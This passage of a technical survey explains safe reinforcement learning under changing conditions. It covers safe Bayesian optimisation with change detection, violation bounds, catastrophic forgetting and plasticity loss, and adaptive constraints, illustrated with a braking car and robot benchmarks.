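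In a small artificial problem, the safe region moved back and forth, and the starting point sometimes became unsafe. SafeOpt continued to treat the starting point as safe. TVSafeOpt removed it from the safe set in time, and its regret was 77 percent lower than SafeOpt's. The comparison was less favourable to TVSafeOpt on a simulated station of three gas compressors with wear and varying demand. Its safe sets contained 74 percent fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40 percent less of the truly safe region, and its regret was 75 percent higher. Some of SafeOpt's advantage in reward presumably came from using unsafe settings.

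### Returning to a backup after a sudden change

Constant shrinking is wasteful if the environment stays the same for weeks and then changes abruptly. Holzapfel and colleagues instead let SafeOpt run normally and watch for evidence of a change. Their algorithm, ETSO, tunes the controller of a quadcopter. After each flight, it does the following:

1. Compare the measured performance with the Gaussian process's prediction.
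2. If the difference is within a threshold that allows for noise and for the model's uncertainty, continue.
3. If it is larger, fly the next round with a backup controller.
4. Set a new safety limit based on how well the backup performs under the new conditions.
5. Discard the old data and the old safe set, and restart SafeOpt from the backup.

ETSO remains safe under three main assumptions, in addition to those of SafeOpt. The backup must be safe in every environmental condition that can occur, the trigger must detect every change that matters, and the controller in use when a change occurs must remain safe through the flight in which its effects first appear. The last assumption requires spare margin, because no trigger can respond to a change before its first effects. The system must also stay in each condition for some minimum time, so that ETSO can learn between changes.

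The threshold for detecting a change is widest during exploration, when SafeOpt tests the settings with the most uncertain outcomes. Changes are therefore hardest to detect when the risk is greatest. The theoretical threshold also grows over time, so Holzapfel and colleagues used a smaller one in practice. This catches more changes but occasionally triggers a restart when nothing has changed.

In one simulated experiment, the gains of the quadcopter's attitude controller were multiplied by 0.65 halfway through each run of 60 flights. A version of SafeOpt that never stopped exploring crashed in all 50 runs. ETSO never crashed. A version of SafeOpt that stopped exploring after 15 flights also never crashed, but it could not adapt to the change and performed worse than ETSO. After a harmless change to a new flight path in the same plane, ETSO did not restart and lost no performance.

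On a real quadcopter, with the gains multiplied by 0.40, the two versions of SafeOpt each crashed in 2 of 10 runs and ETSO crashed in none. This result is weak evidence on its own and much less convincing than the simulation. A method with a 20 percent crash rate would get through ten runs without a crash about 11 percent of the time.

The TVSafeOpt paper argues that relying on a trigger is a safety risk because the trigger may miss a change. TVSafeOpt doesn't use a trigger, but it requires a known limit on how fast the environment can change. A limit large enough to cover a sudden jump would soon leave the safe set empty. TVSafeOpt is therefore better suited to gradual wear, while ETSO is better suited to rare, abrupt changes if its backup is robust enough.

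Neither is fast enough for the car on the wet road. A monitor could detect within a tenth of a second of braking that the car is decelerating at 4 m/s² instead of 5, but by then the car would be too close to the wall to stop. The controller would have to test the brakes briefly while the car still had more than enough room to stop.

In medicine, new patients may differ from those in the old records. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) adapts SafeOpt to this case, with versions for sudden changes and for gradual drift. If such a difference is possible, the algorithm first observes new patients for a set number of steps and then reweights the records. It handles the standard treatment and the fallback's choice separately from experimental doses, and it aims for a chosen rate of safety violations rather than zero.

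### Bounds on total violations

TVSafeOpt and ETSO choose one setting at a time. In constrained Markov decision processes, actions also affect later states, and most theoretical results for changing environments bound the total constraint violation over a whole run. These results differ in what they allow to change and in how they add up violations.

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, allow rewards, constraints and dynamics to change within a variation budget B, the limit on total change introduced in the previous section. Their algorithm discards its estimates at regular intervals and uses a slightly stricter safety constraint than required. It keeps a running tally of shortfalls against this stricter constraint and gives safety more weight relative to reward as the tally rises. Over K episodes, dynamic regret grows as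 B^(1/3)·K^(4/5), with a proven guarantee of zero constraint violation.

"Zero" refers to the expected sum over all episodes, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones, as under a cumulative reward floor. The theorem applies only to very long runs and requires a policy that satisfies the constraint by some margin in every episode. For a problem with five states, two actions, five steps per episode and a margin of 1, the formula requires more than 10⁵⁰ episodes. In a simulated grid world, the algorithm met the constraint much sooner, while two methods that ignored either the constraint or the change did not meet it.

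In *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) count only violations, without letting any surplus offset them, because avoiding a collision tomorrow does not undo a crash today. They start from a 2009 result by Mannor and colleagues, which shows that if an adversary chooses the constraints, no algorithm can keep both regret and total violation growing more slowly than the number of episodes. Regret here is measured against the best fixed policy that meets the constraints on average.

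Stradi and colleagues address this with guarantees that depend on C, a measure of how far rewards and costs depart in total from those of a fixed environment. Over T episodes, regret and total violation are both of order √T + C, even if the learner doesn't know C. In the worst case, C grows in proportion to T, and so do regret and violation, which is consistent with the impossibility result.

C suits brief disturbances better than lasting changes. Suppose the cost of one action rises by 0.1 halfway through 10,000 episodes and stays there. The change adds 0.1 to a variation budget only once, but it adds 0.1 to C in each of the remaining 5,000 episodes. C is therefore 500, which is five times √T. The dynamics must also stay fixed, so the result does not cover changes such as a road freezing.

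The algorithm's use of optimistic cost estimates is a further reason for caution. It treats a poorly known action as safe until the data show otherwise, and it becomes more optimistic as the value of C it allows for increases. Fallback methods use pessimistic estimates to decide whether an action is safe. Optimism keeps regret low, but it also leads to the violations in the bound.

*Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026), the newest of these results, studies bandit problems in which each option's costs and constraints can change. It explicitly allows momentary violations. The algorithm increases the constraint's weight after a violation and decreases it after a round that satisfies the constraint by a margin. In the table, V is the total change in the options' costs, and P measures how much the best choice changes from round to round.

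| Result | What may change | Regret | Total violation | Can safe rounds offset unsafe ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Rewards, constraints, dynamics | B^(1/3)·K^(4/5), dynamic | 0 for very large K | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues | Rewards, constraints | √T + C, against a fixed policy | √T + C | No |
| Si Salem | Costs, constraints | The smaller of √(PT) and V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), dynamic | √T | Yes |

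Si Salem's regret bound matches the best possible rate if the learner knows P and V. Otherwise the regret bound is weaker, but the violation bound is the same. The bound on total violation grows with √T, so the bound on average violation per round shrinks as T grows. But with two options and a margin of 0.5, the proof multiplies √T by at least 19,652, which makes the bound uninformative for runs of fewer than about 386 million rounds.

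The proof also assumes that one fixed mixture of options satisfies every constraint by a margin in every round. That mixture would be a good fallback, but the algorithm doesn't know which one it is and finds acceptable choices partly by violating the constraints.

These bounds are useful when harm adds up and no single instance is serious, as with energy use or server load, but they do not rule out a violation in any given episode. Coursey and colleagues consider even temporary violations unacceptable when a controller runs a physical system. A machine that can break needs a certificate that holds at every step, even if total harm is bounded.

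### Responding to a detected change

The steps of ETSO and the shrinking sets of TVSafeOpt can together form a general procedure for a system with a fallback. Suppose the car is 40 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second when a sensor detects rain.

1. **Fall back.** The fallback takes control at once, before anybody knows how serious the change is. Waiting for a better estimate would use up the room that the fallback needs.
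2. **Shrink the safe set.** The check drops every certificate that depends on the old braking figure and uses a pessimistic one, say 3 m/s². From 10 metres per second, the car then needs 16.7 metres to stop, so its state is still recoverable. If it were not, the fallback should brake as hard as possible anyway, to make the collision less severe.
3. **Recertify.** The car brakes briefly several times while it has plenty of room. If the results lie between 3.9 and 4.1 m/s², the designer's rule might allow a little for error and set the new figure at 3.8. The check then recalculates which states are recoverable. At 12 metres from the wall, the highest permitted speed is now 9.5 metres per second, compared with 11.0 on the dry road.
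4. **Resume.** The task policy regains control inside the new safe set, with an extra margin at first, and expansion starts again from there. The monitor keeps running, and the new braking figure starts to age immediately.

In step 3, the designer must test the fallback as well as the task policy. If the brakes have failed altogether, restarting from the old fallback repeats the original mistake. The designer then needs a second fallback that does not depend on the brakes, such as steering into an empty field.

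## Retraining after a change without forgetting what was safe

After a change, the learner has to retrain its policy for the new conditions, but the old ones may return. A self-driving car that adapts to dry roads over the summer will need to drive on ice again in winter. If its policy is a neural network, the summer's training may have erased that skill, and relearning it on icy roads would be dangerous.

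### How a network forgets

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes *catastrophic forgetting* as the abrupt loss of an earlier skill while a network learns a new one. Both skills depend on the same weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and training on the new skill changes them without preserving the old one.

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Suppose a network sets the gap to the car in front, in seconds, as

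gap = w₁ + w₂·x

where x is 1 on a dry road and 0 on ice. In winter it learns a gap of 6 seconds, so w₁ is 6 and w₂ is still 0. In spring it has to learn a gap of 2 seconds for dry roads. Both weights contribute equally to the error there, so ordinary training lowers both by the same amount and stops at w₁ = 4 and w₂ = −2. The gap on dry roads is now correct, but when the ice returns, the car keeps a gap of only 4 seconds. The weights w₁ = 6 and w₂ = −4 would have been right for both seasons.

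Kirkpatrick and colleagues' remedy, *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered before. Training then minimises

loss on the new task + Σ (λ/2)·Fᵢ·(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old behaviour depended on it, and λ sets the overall strength. The penalty works like a spring on each weight, stiff for important weights and slack for the rest. On ice, x was 0 and w₂ had no effect, so F₂ is 0. The spring holds w₁ at 6 and lets w₂ fall to −4. Equally stiff springs would do worse. With a stiffness of 2 on both weights and half the squared error as the loss, the car would keep a gap of 5 seconds on ice and 4 on dry roads, which is wrong in both cases.

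Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, using a scale on which human-level play on all ten would total 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1 because the agents never mastered more than one game at a time. With EWC, they learned to play several.

A new task can still outweigh EWC's penalty on changing weights. In the grid worlds of *SafeAdapt* (2026), agents could forget safe behaviour under both EWC and ordinary retraining. The paper's method computes a region of weight values in which the old task stays safe and keeps every update inside it. It was the only method in the comparison that preserved perfect safety on the old task. But its certificate has to cover every safety-critical state, which limits it to small, discrete problems.

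Large pretrained networks may forget much less. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) fine-tuned vision-language-action robot models on one task after another and found little or no forgetting, even without a remedy such as EWC. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports similar resistance. However, a model that can still do a task may no longer stay within a safety limit while doing it.

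### When a network stops learning

A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of equally difficult image tasks. The networks classified up to 88 percent of test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

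In the same paper, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. The robot walked well until the first change and then got worse with each new floor. Even with constant friction, its performance collapsed after about 3 million steps, and after 20 million it failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive, the remaining ones had become less diverse, and the weights had kept growing. Pulling all weights slightly towards zero and continually resetting a few little-used units to random values largely prevented the decline.

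Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the amount of randomness in PPO's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. According to Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, noise in the environment can speed up the loss on harder tasks and slow it on easier ones. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) concludes that networks can keep their plasticity under gradual change and that most earlier studies used artificially abrupt changes. Gradual wear may therefore be less of a problem for plasticity than sudden damage such as a broken leg.

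*Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) shows both failures on a real robot that opens jars. After learning to lift lids, the robot trained with one method gripped a lid it had previously known to unscrew and tried to pull it straight off. Earlier, the same robot had not properly learned a clockwise turn, and it failed 15 of 20 attempts because it kept turning counterclockwise.

Forgetting in the task policy mainly lowers reward and causes more overrides, because a valid check still blocks dangerous actions. Forgetting is much more serious in a component that the check relies on. RECREG, for example, trains its fallback and its risk estimates alongside the task policy, and *Leave no Trace* does the same with its reset policy. If such a network forgets how to recover on ice, the agent is no longer protected there. A designer can prevent this by freezing the fallback's weights,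 but a frozen fallback does not adapt, so a change in the environment can still invalidate its certificate.

### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

Coursey and colleagues tested whether existing algorithms could adapt, remember and stay safe at the same time. They used three simulated robots:

- A two-legged "cheetah" has to run fast but stay below 3.21 metres per second. Every million steps, it loses its front or back leg or gets it back, for eight stages in total.
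- A four-legged "ant" has a limit of 2.62 metres per second and loses two legs at a time on the same schedule.
- A robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, with 2 million steps for each task, and then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost at each step is its tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies flat.

They trained each algorithm with five random seeds. *Forgetting* is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a condition and the start of the next, as a share of what the learner had gained there. For the arm, they used the success rate instead of reward. The cost includes violations during training, averaged over visits.

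CPO, one of the algorithms in the table, limits the average cost. CPPO-PID subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjusts the multiple with a PID controller. Safe EWC and CF-EWC are Coursey and colleagues' own methods.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
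| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 79% | 126,259 |

On the cheetah task, CPO had a 93 percent lower cost than PPO but forgot more than twice as much. Safe EWC had the lowest cost and forgot less than either, but earned about a fifth less reward than PPO.

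Safe EWC's advantage over CPO in cost is uncertain. With all legs intact, Safe EWC's cost was 433 and CPO's was 832. But with the front leg missing, CPO's was only 39 and Safe EWC's was 359, with a standard deviation of 613 across seeds. The result for the ant is clearer, with a cost of 312 for Safe EWC and 886 for CPO, and standard deviations below 100.

A low cost is also ambiguous here, because a robot that runs badly rarely breaks the speed limit. PPO's cost was about 20,000 with the intact cheetah and about 1,000 with either leg missing. The main danger therefore came when the robot had all its legs again and could run fast.

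CPPO-PID had the lowest cost on the arm task, but it pushed the button in only 3 percent of attempts and never closed the tap or the drawer. Its cost was presumably low because an arm that achieves so little seldom disturbs the mug. Safe EWC had the second-lowest cost, but it never closed the drawer either. Low forgetting means little in such cases, because the learner had hardly any skill to lose.

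CPO learned the tasks, but its cost jumped when the arm's task switched from the tap to the button, even though the rule about the mug had not changed. It jumped again the second time the button task appeared. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgot the safety limit when the reward changed. Part of the jump could also come from the arm trying new movements near the mug.

### Why protecting the safe weights was not enough

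Safe EWC combines the EWC penalty with a simple change to the reward:

new reward = reward − 5 × cost

The cheetah's reward is roughly its speed, and each step above the speed limit incurs a safety cost of 1, which lowers the reward by 5. Running at 3.5 metres per second therefore gives about 3.5 − 5 = −1.5 per step, while running just below the limit gives about 3.2. Staying below the limit is better rewarded in every condition, and EWC is meant to preserve this behaviour. For the arm, a mug lying flat reduces the reward by 450 per step. Coursey and colleagues acknowledge that changing the reward in this way can hurt performance on complex tasks.

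Their experiments do not show how much EWC contributes. On the cheetah task, adding EWC to PPO left forgetting at 0.242, and also adding a cost penalty to the reward lowered it to 0.180. They did not test the penalty without EWC, so the improvement could come mostly from the penalty.

They also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results matched those of PPO with EWC and no cost term to the last digit. They suggest this happened because the cost term was too weak relative to the other terms in the loss. A simpler explanation is that a recorded cost is a fixed number by the time the network updates its weights, so adding it to the loss does not change the direction of the update.

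CF-EWC tries to protect only the weights behind safe behaviour, and does not change the reward. When it estimates a weight's importance from the old task, it divides each sample's contribution by 1 plus that sample's cost. Safe samples count fully and costly ones count less, so the learner can more easily change the weights that led to violations.

This barely improved safety. On the cheetah task, the cost was 6,294, compared with 6,423 for ordinary EWC. The penalty only discourages change, and the reward gives the learner no incentive to slow down. The weighting is also weak here, because a step above the speed limit has a cost of 1 and still counts half as much as a safe step. If nearly every step in the sample is too fast, the method does little more than cut the protection on every weight by about half.

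The study leaves the hardest part of safe exploration open. Coursey and colleagues told the learner about every change, so it never had to detect one. Their constraints were also soft, so violations reduced a score or counted towards an average but did not end the experiment. A real machine that broke during the first stage could not continue to the second, where the learner has to remember what was safe.

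### Limits that adapt to current conditions

A learner can also keep its general safety goal and recalculate its detailed limits when conditions change. In 2026, Tomashevskiy proposed three ways to do this and tested them mainly on a simulated car merging onto a busy motorway. All three summarise conditions in a *context*, which can include traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise.

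*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* describes LILAC+, which sets the required gaps and times to collision according to the current and predicted context. It also turns a total safety budget into a limit for each step:

limit = (B/N) / (1 + αR + β·max(0, ρ − 1))

B is the remaining budget, N is the number of steps left, and R is the predicted risk. ρ measures how fast the learner will have to adapt relative to how fast it can, and α and β are constants. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps and no extra risk, the limit is 0.1. If dense traffic raises αR to 1, the limit falls to 0.05. If the proposed action would break a limit, the system replaces it with a permitted action or a cautious fallback.

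In 30 runs from ten seeds, an unconstrained learner averaged 165.1 violations, a learner with fixed constraints 4.76, and LILAC+ 1.55. Their rewards were 178, 119 and 110, respectively. Fixed constraints removed 97 percent of the violations, and LILAC+ removed two thirds of the rest. LILAC+ guarantees that each action meets the current limits if a permitted action exists, but those limits may be wrong if the context is estimated incorrectly. The experiment hardly tested this risk, because the detector read the context directly from the simulator.

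**Adjustment speed.** *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* builds a method on the idea behind ρ. One network condenses recent experience into a list of numbers that describes the context, and another forecasts how far this description will shift. The method divides the forecast shift by the largest shift from which the learner has typically recovered. If the ratio exceeds 1, the method tightens the limits before the change arrives. For example, if the forecast shift is 3 and the learner has typically recovered from shifts of up to 2, the ratio is 1.5 and the method tightens the limits.

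The threshold can be too high, because the formula uses only the shifts from which the learner recovered. Suppose it recovered from all of 100 shifts of size 1 but from only 40 of 100 shifts of size 3. The 95th percentile of the 140 recoveries is 3, so the method would class a shift of size 3 as manageable, even though the learner usually failed to recover from one. Loss of plasticity makes this worse, since a learner may no longer recover from shifts it once handled.

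Over ten seeds, the violation rate in the 1,000 steps after a change fell from 6.9 percent to 4.4 percent. But the context changed every two steps on average, so each of these periods included about 500 more changes, and the figure does not measure recovery from a single change. The peak violation rate was 3.4 percent with the override alone and 5.4 percent with the full method. The paper does not report the reward, so the effect of this caution on reward is unknown. Its safety argument covers the predicted risk of the next action, while the reduction in actual violations is only an experimental result.

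**Forecast constraints.** Tomashevskiy's third method predicts the context of upcoming episodes and surrounds the prediction with a region that should contain the true context with probability 1 − α. It then forecasts a cautious value within that region for the car's clearance, which is the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a speed-dependent minimum. A filter simulates several manoeuvres and accepts only those that keep enough clearance for every context in the region. If it finds none, the car falls back on a cautious action such as braking in its lane.

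When each episode had a 30 percent chance of a new context, the collision rate for DQN, a standard learning algorithm, fell from 18.8 to 0.2 percent. The average for DQN and PPO was 17.5 percent with no constraint, 6.7 percent with a fixed constraint, 2.7 percent when the constraint followed the current context, and 0.2 percent with the full method. Adapting the constraint helped much more here than in the LILAC+ experiment, where fixed constraints had already removed nearly all violations, so the benefit apparently depends a lot on how well the designer chose the fixed constraint. These results come from only three seeds. Collisions also fell on three other road layouts, but the published averages for the merging and highway tasks appear to have been swapped.

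This method has a probabilistic guarantee. If each clearance forecast is too high with probability at most q, the car keeps its margin for n steps with probability at least

1 − α − nq

With α at 0.05, q at 0.01 and ten steps, this is 0.85. For a drive of 1,000 steps, the paper adds up the risks of 100 such blocks, which gives 15, and a bound on a probability is useless above 1. For the total to be 0.01, each block's risk would have to be only 0.0001. If half of that were allowed for errors in the context, setting the size of the region from past forecast errors would take about 20,000 episodes, many of which would be out of date in a changing environment.

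The theorem also covers only steps where the filter finds an acceptable manoeuvre. It does not show that braking works when the filter finds none, so the method still needs a certified fallback.

### One policy, a library or a fixed fallback

A designer who expects conditions to change can keep retraining one policy, store a separate policy for each known condition, or keep one fallback and retest it periodically.

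A single adapting policy needs the least storage and can handle conditions that nobody foresaw. It suits the task policy, whose mistakes the check can catch. To detect forgetting, the designer should run the policy in a simulator under every earlier condition after each update. A rising violation rate in these tests is a sign of forgetting, and it can appear while performance under current conditions is still improving. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) recommends independent tests after each update and a way to return to the previous version. It also warns that a limited store of old experience may lack the rare states that matter most for safety. Loss of plasticity shows up as slower adaptation. If the policy needed 200 episodes to adapt to the first change, 350 to the second and 600 to a third of similar size, the designer should reset part of the network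 or train a new one.

A library of fallback policies suits conditions that recur, such as seasons, payloads or known kinds of damage. Each entry should contain a frozen fallback, its certificate and a model of the conditions it covers. Training a new entry cannot damage an old one, but the system may choose the wrong entry. The library is failing if none of the stored models predicts recent data well or the system keeps switching between entries.

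Suppose the car's library contains braking figures of 5 m/s² for dry roads, 4 for wet roads and 1 for ice. If the sensors cannot distinguish wet roads from dry ones, the check should use 4. If a brake test gives 2.5, no entry matches, and the highest safe figure in the library is 1. When the car is twelve metres from the wall, a new entry certified at 2.3 would raise the speed limit from 4.9 m/s to 7.4 m/s.

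A library works poorly for slow wear because old conditions never return exactly. A fixed fallback with periodic recertification is simpler. If the brakes lose at most 0.02 m/s² per week and the certificate allows for a loss of 0.2 m/s², the next test is due within ten weeks. If a test shows that they are wearing twice as fast, the interval has to be at most five weeks. The fallback is becoming inadequate if the certified region shrinks from test to test, or if overrides become frequent in states that used to be safe. If a brake test fails, the certificate is already invalid, and the car should slow down without waiting for the next scheduled test.

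For a machine that can break, the safest arrangement is usually a task policy that keeps adapting and a frozen fallback that can override it, with a library if conditions recur. If a car's task policy forgets how to drive on ice, the fallback's braking is unaffected. The task policy may drive slowly and trigger many overrides in the first days of winter, but it can relearn while the fallback protects the car.
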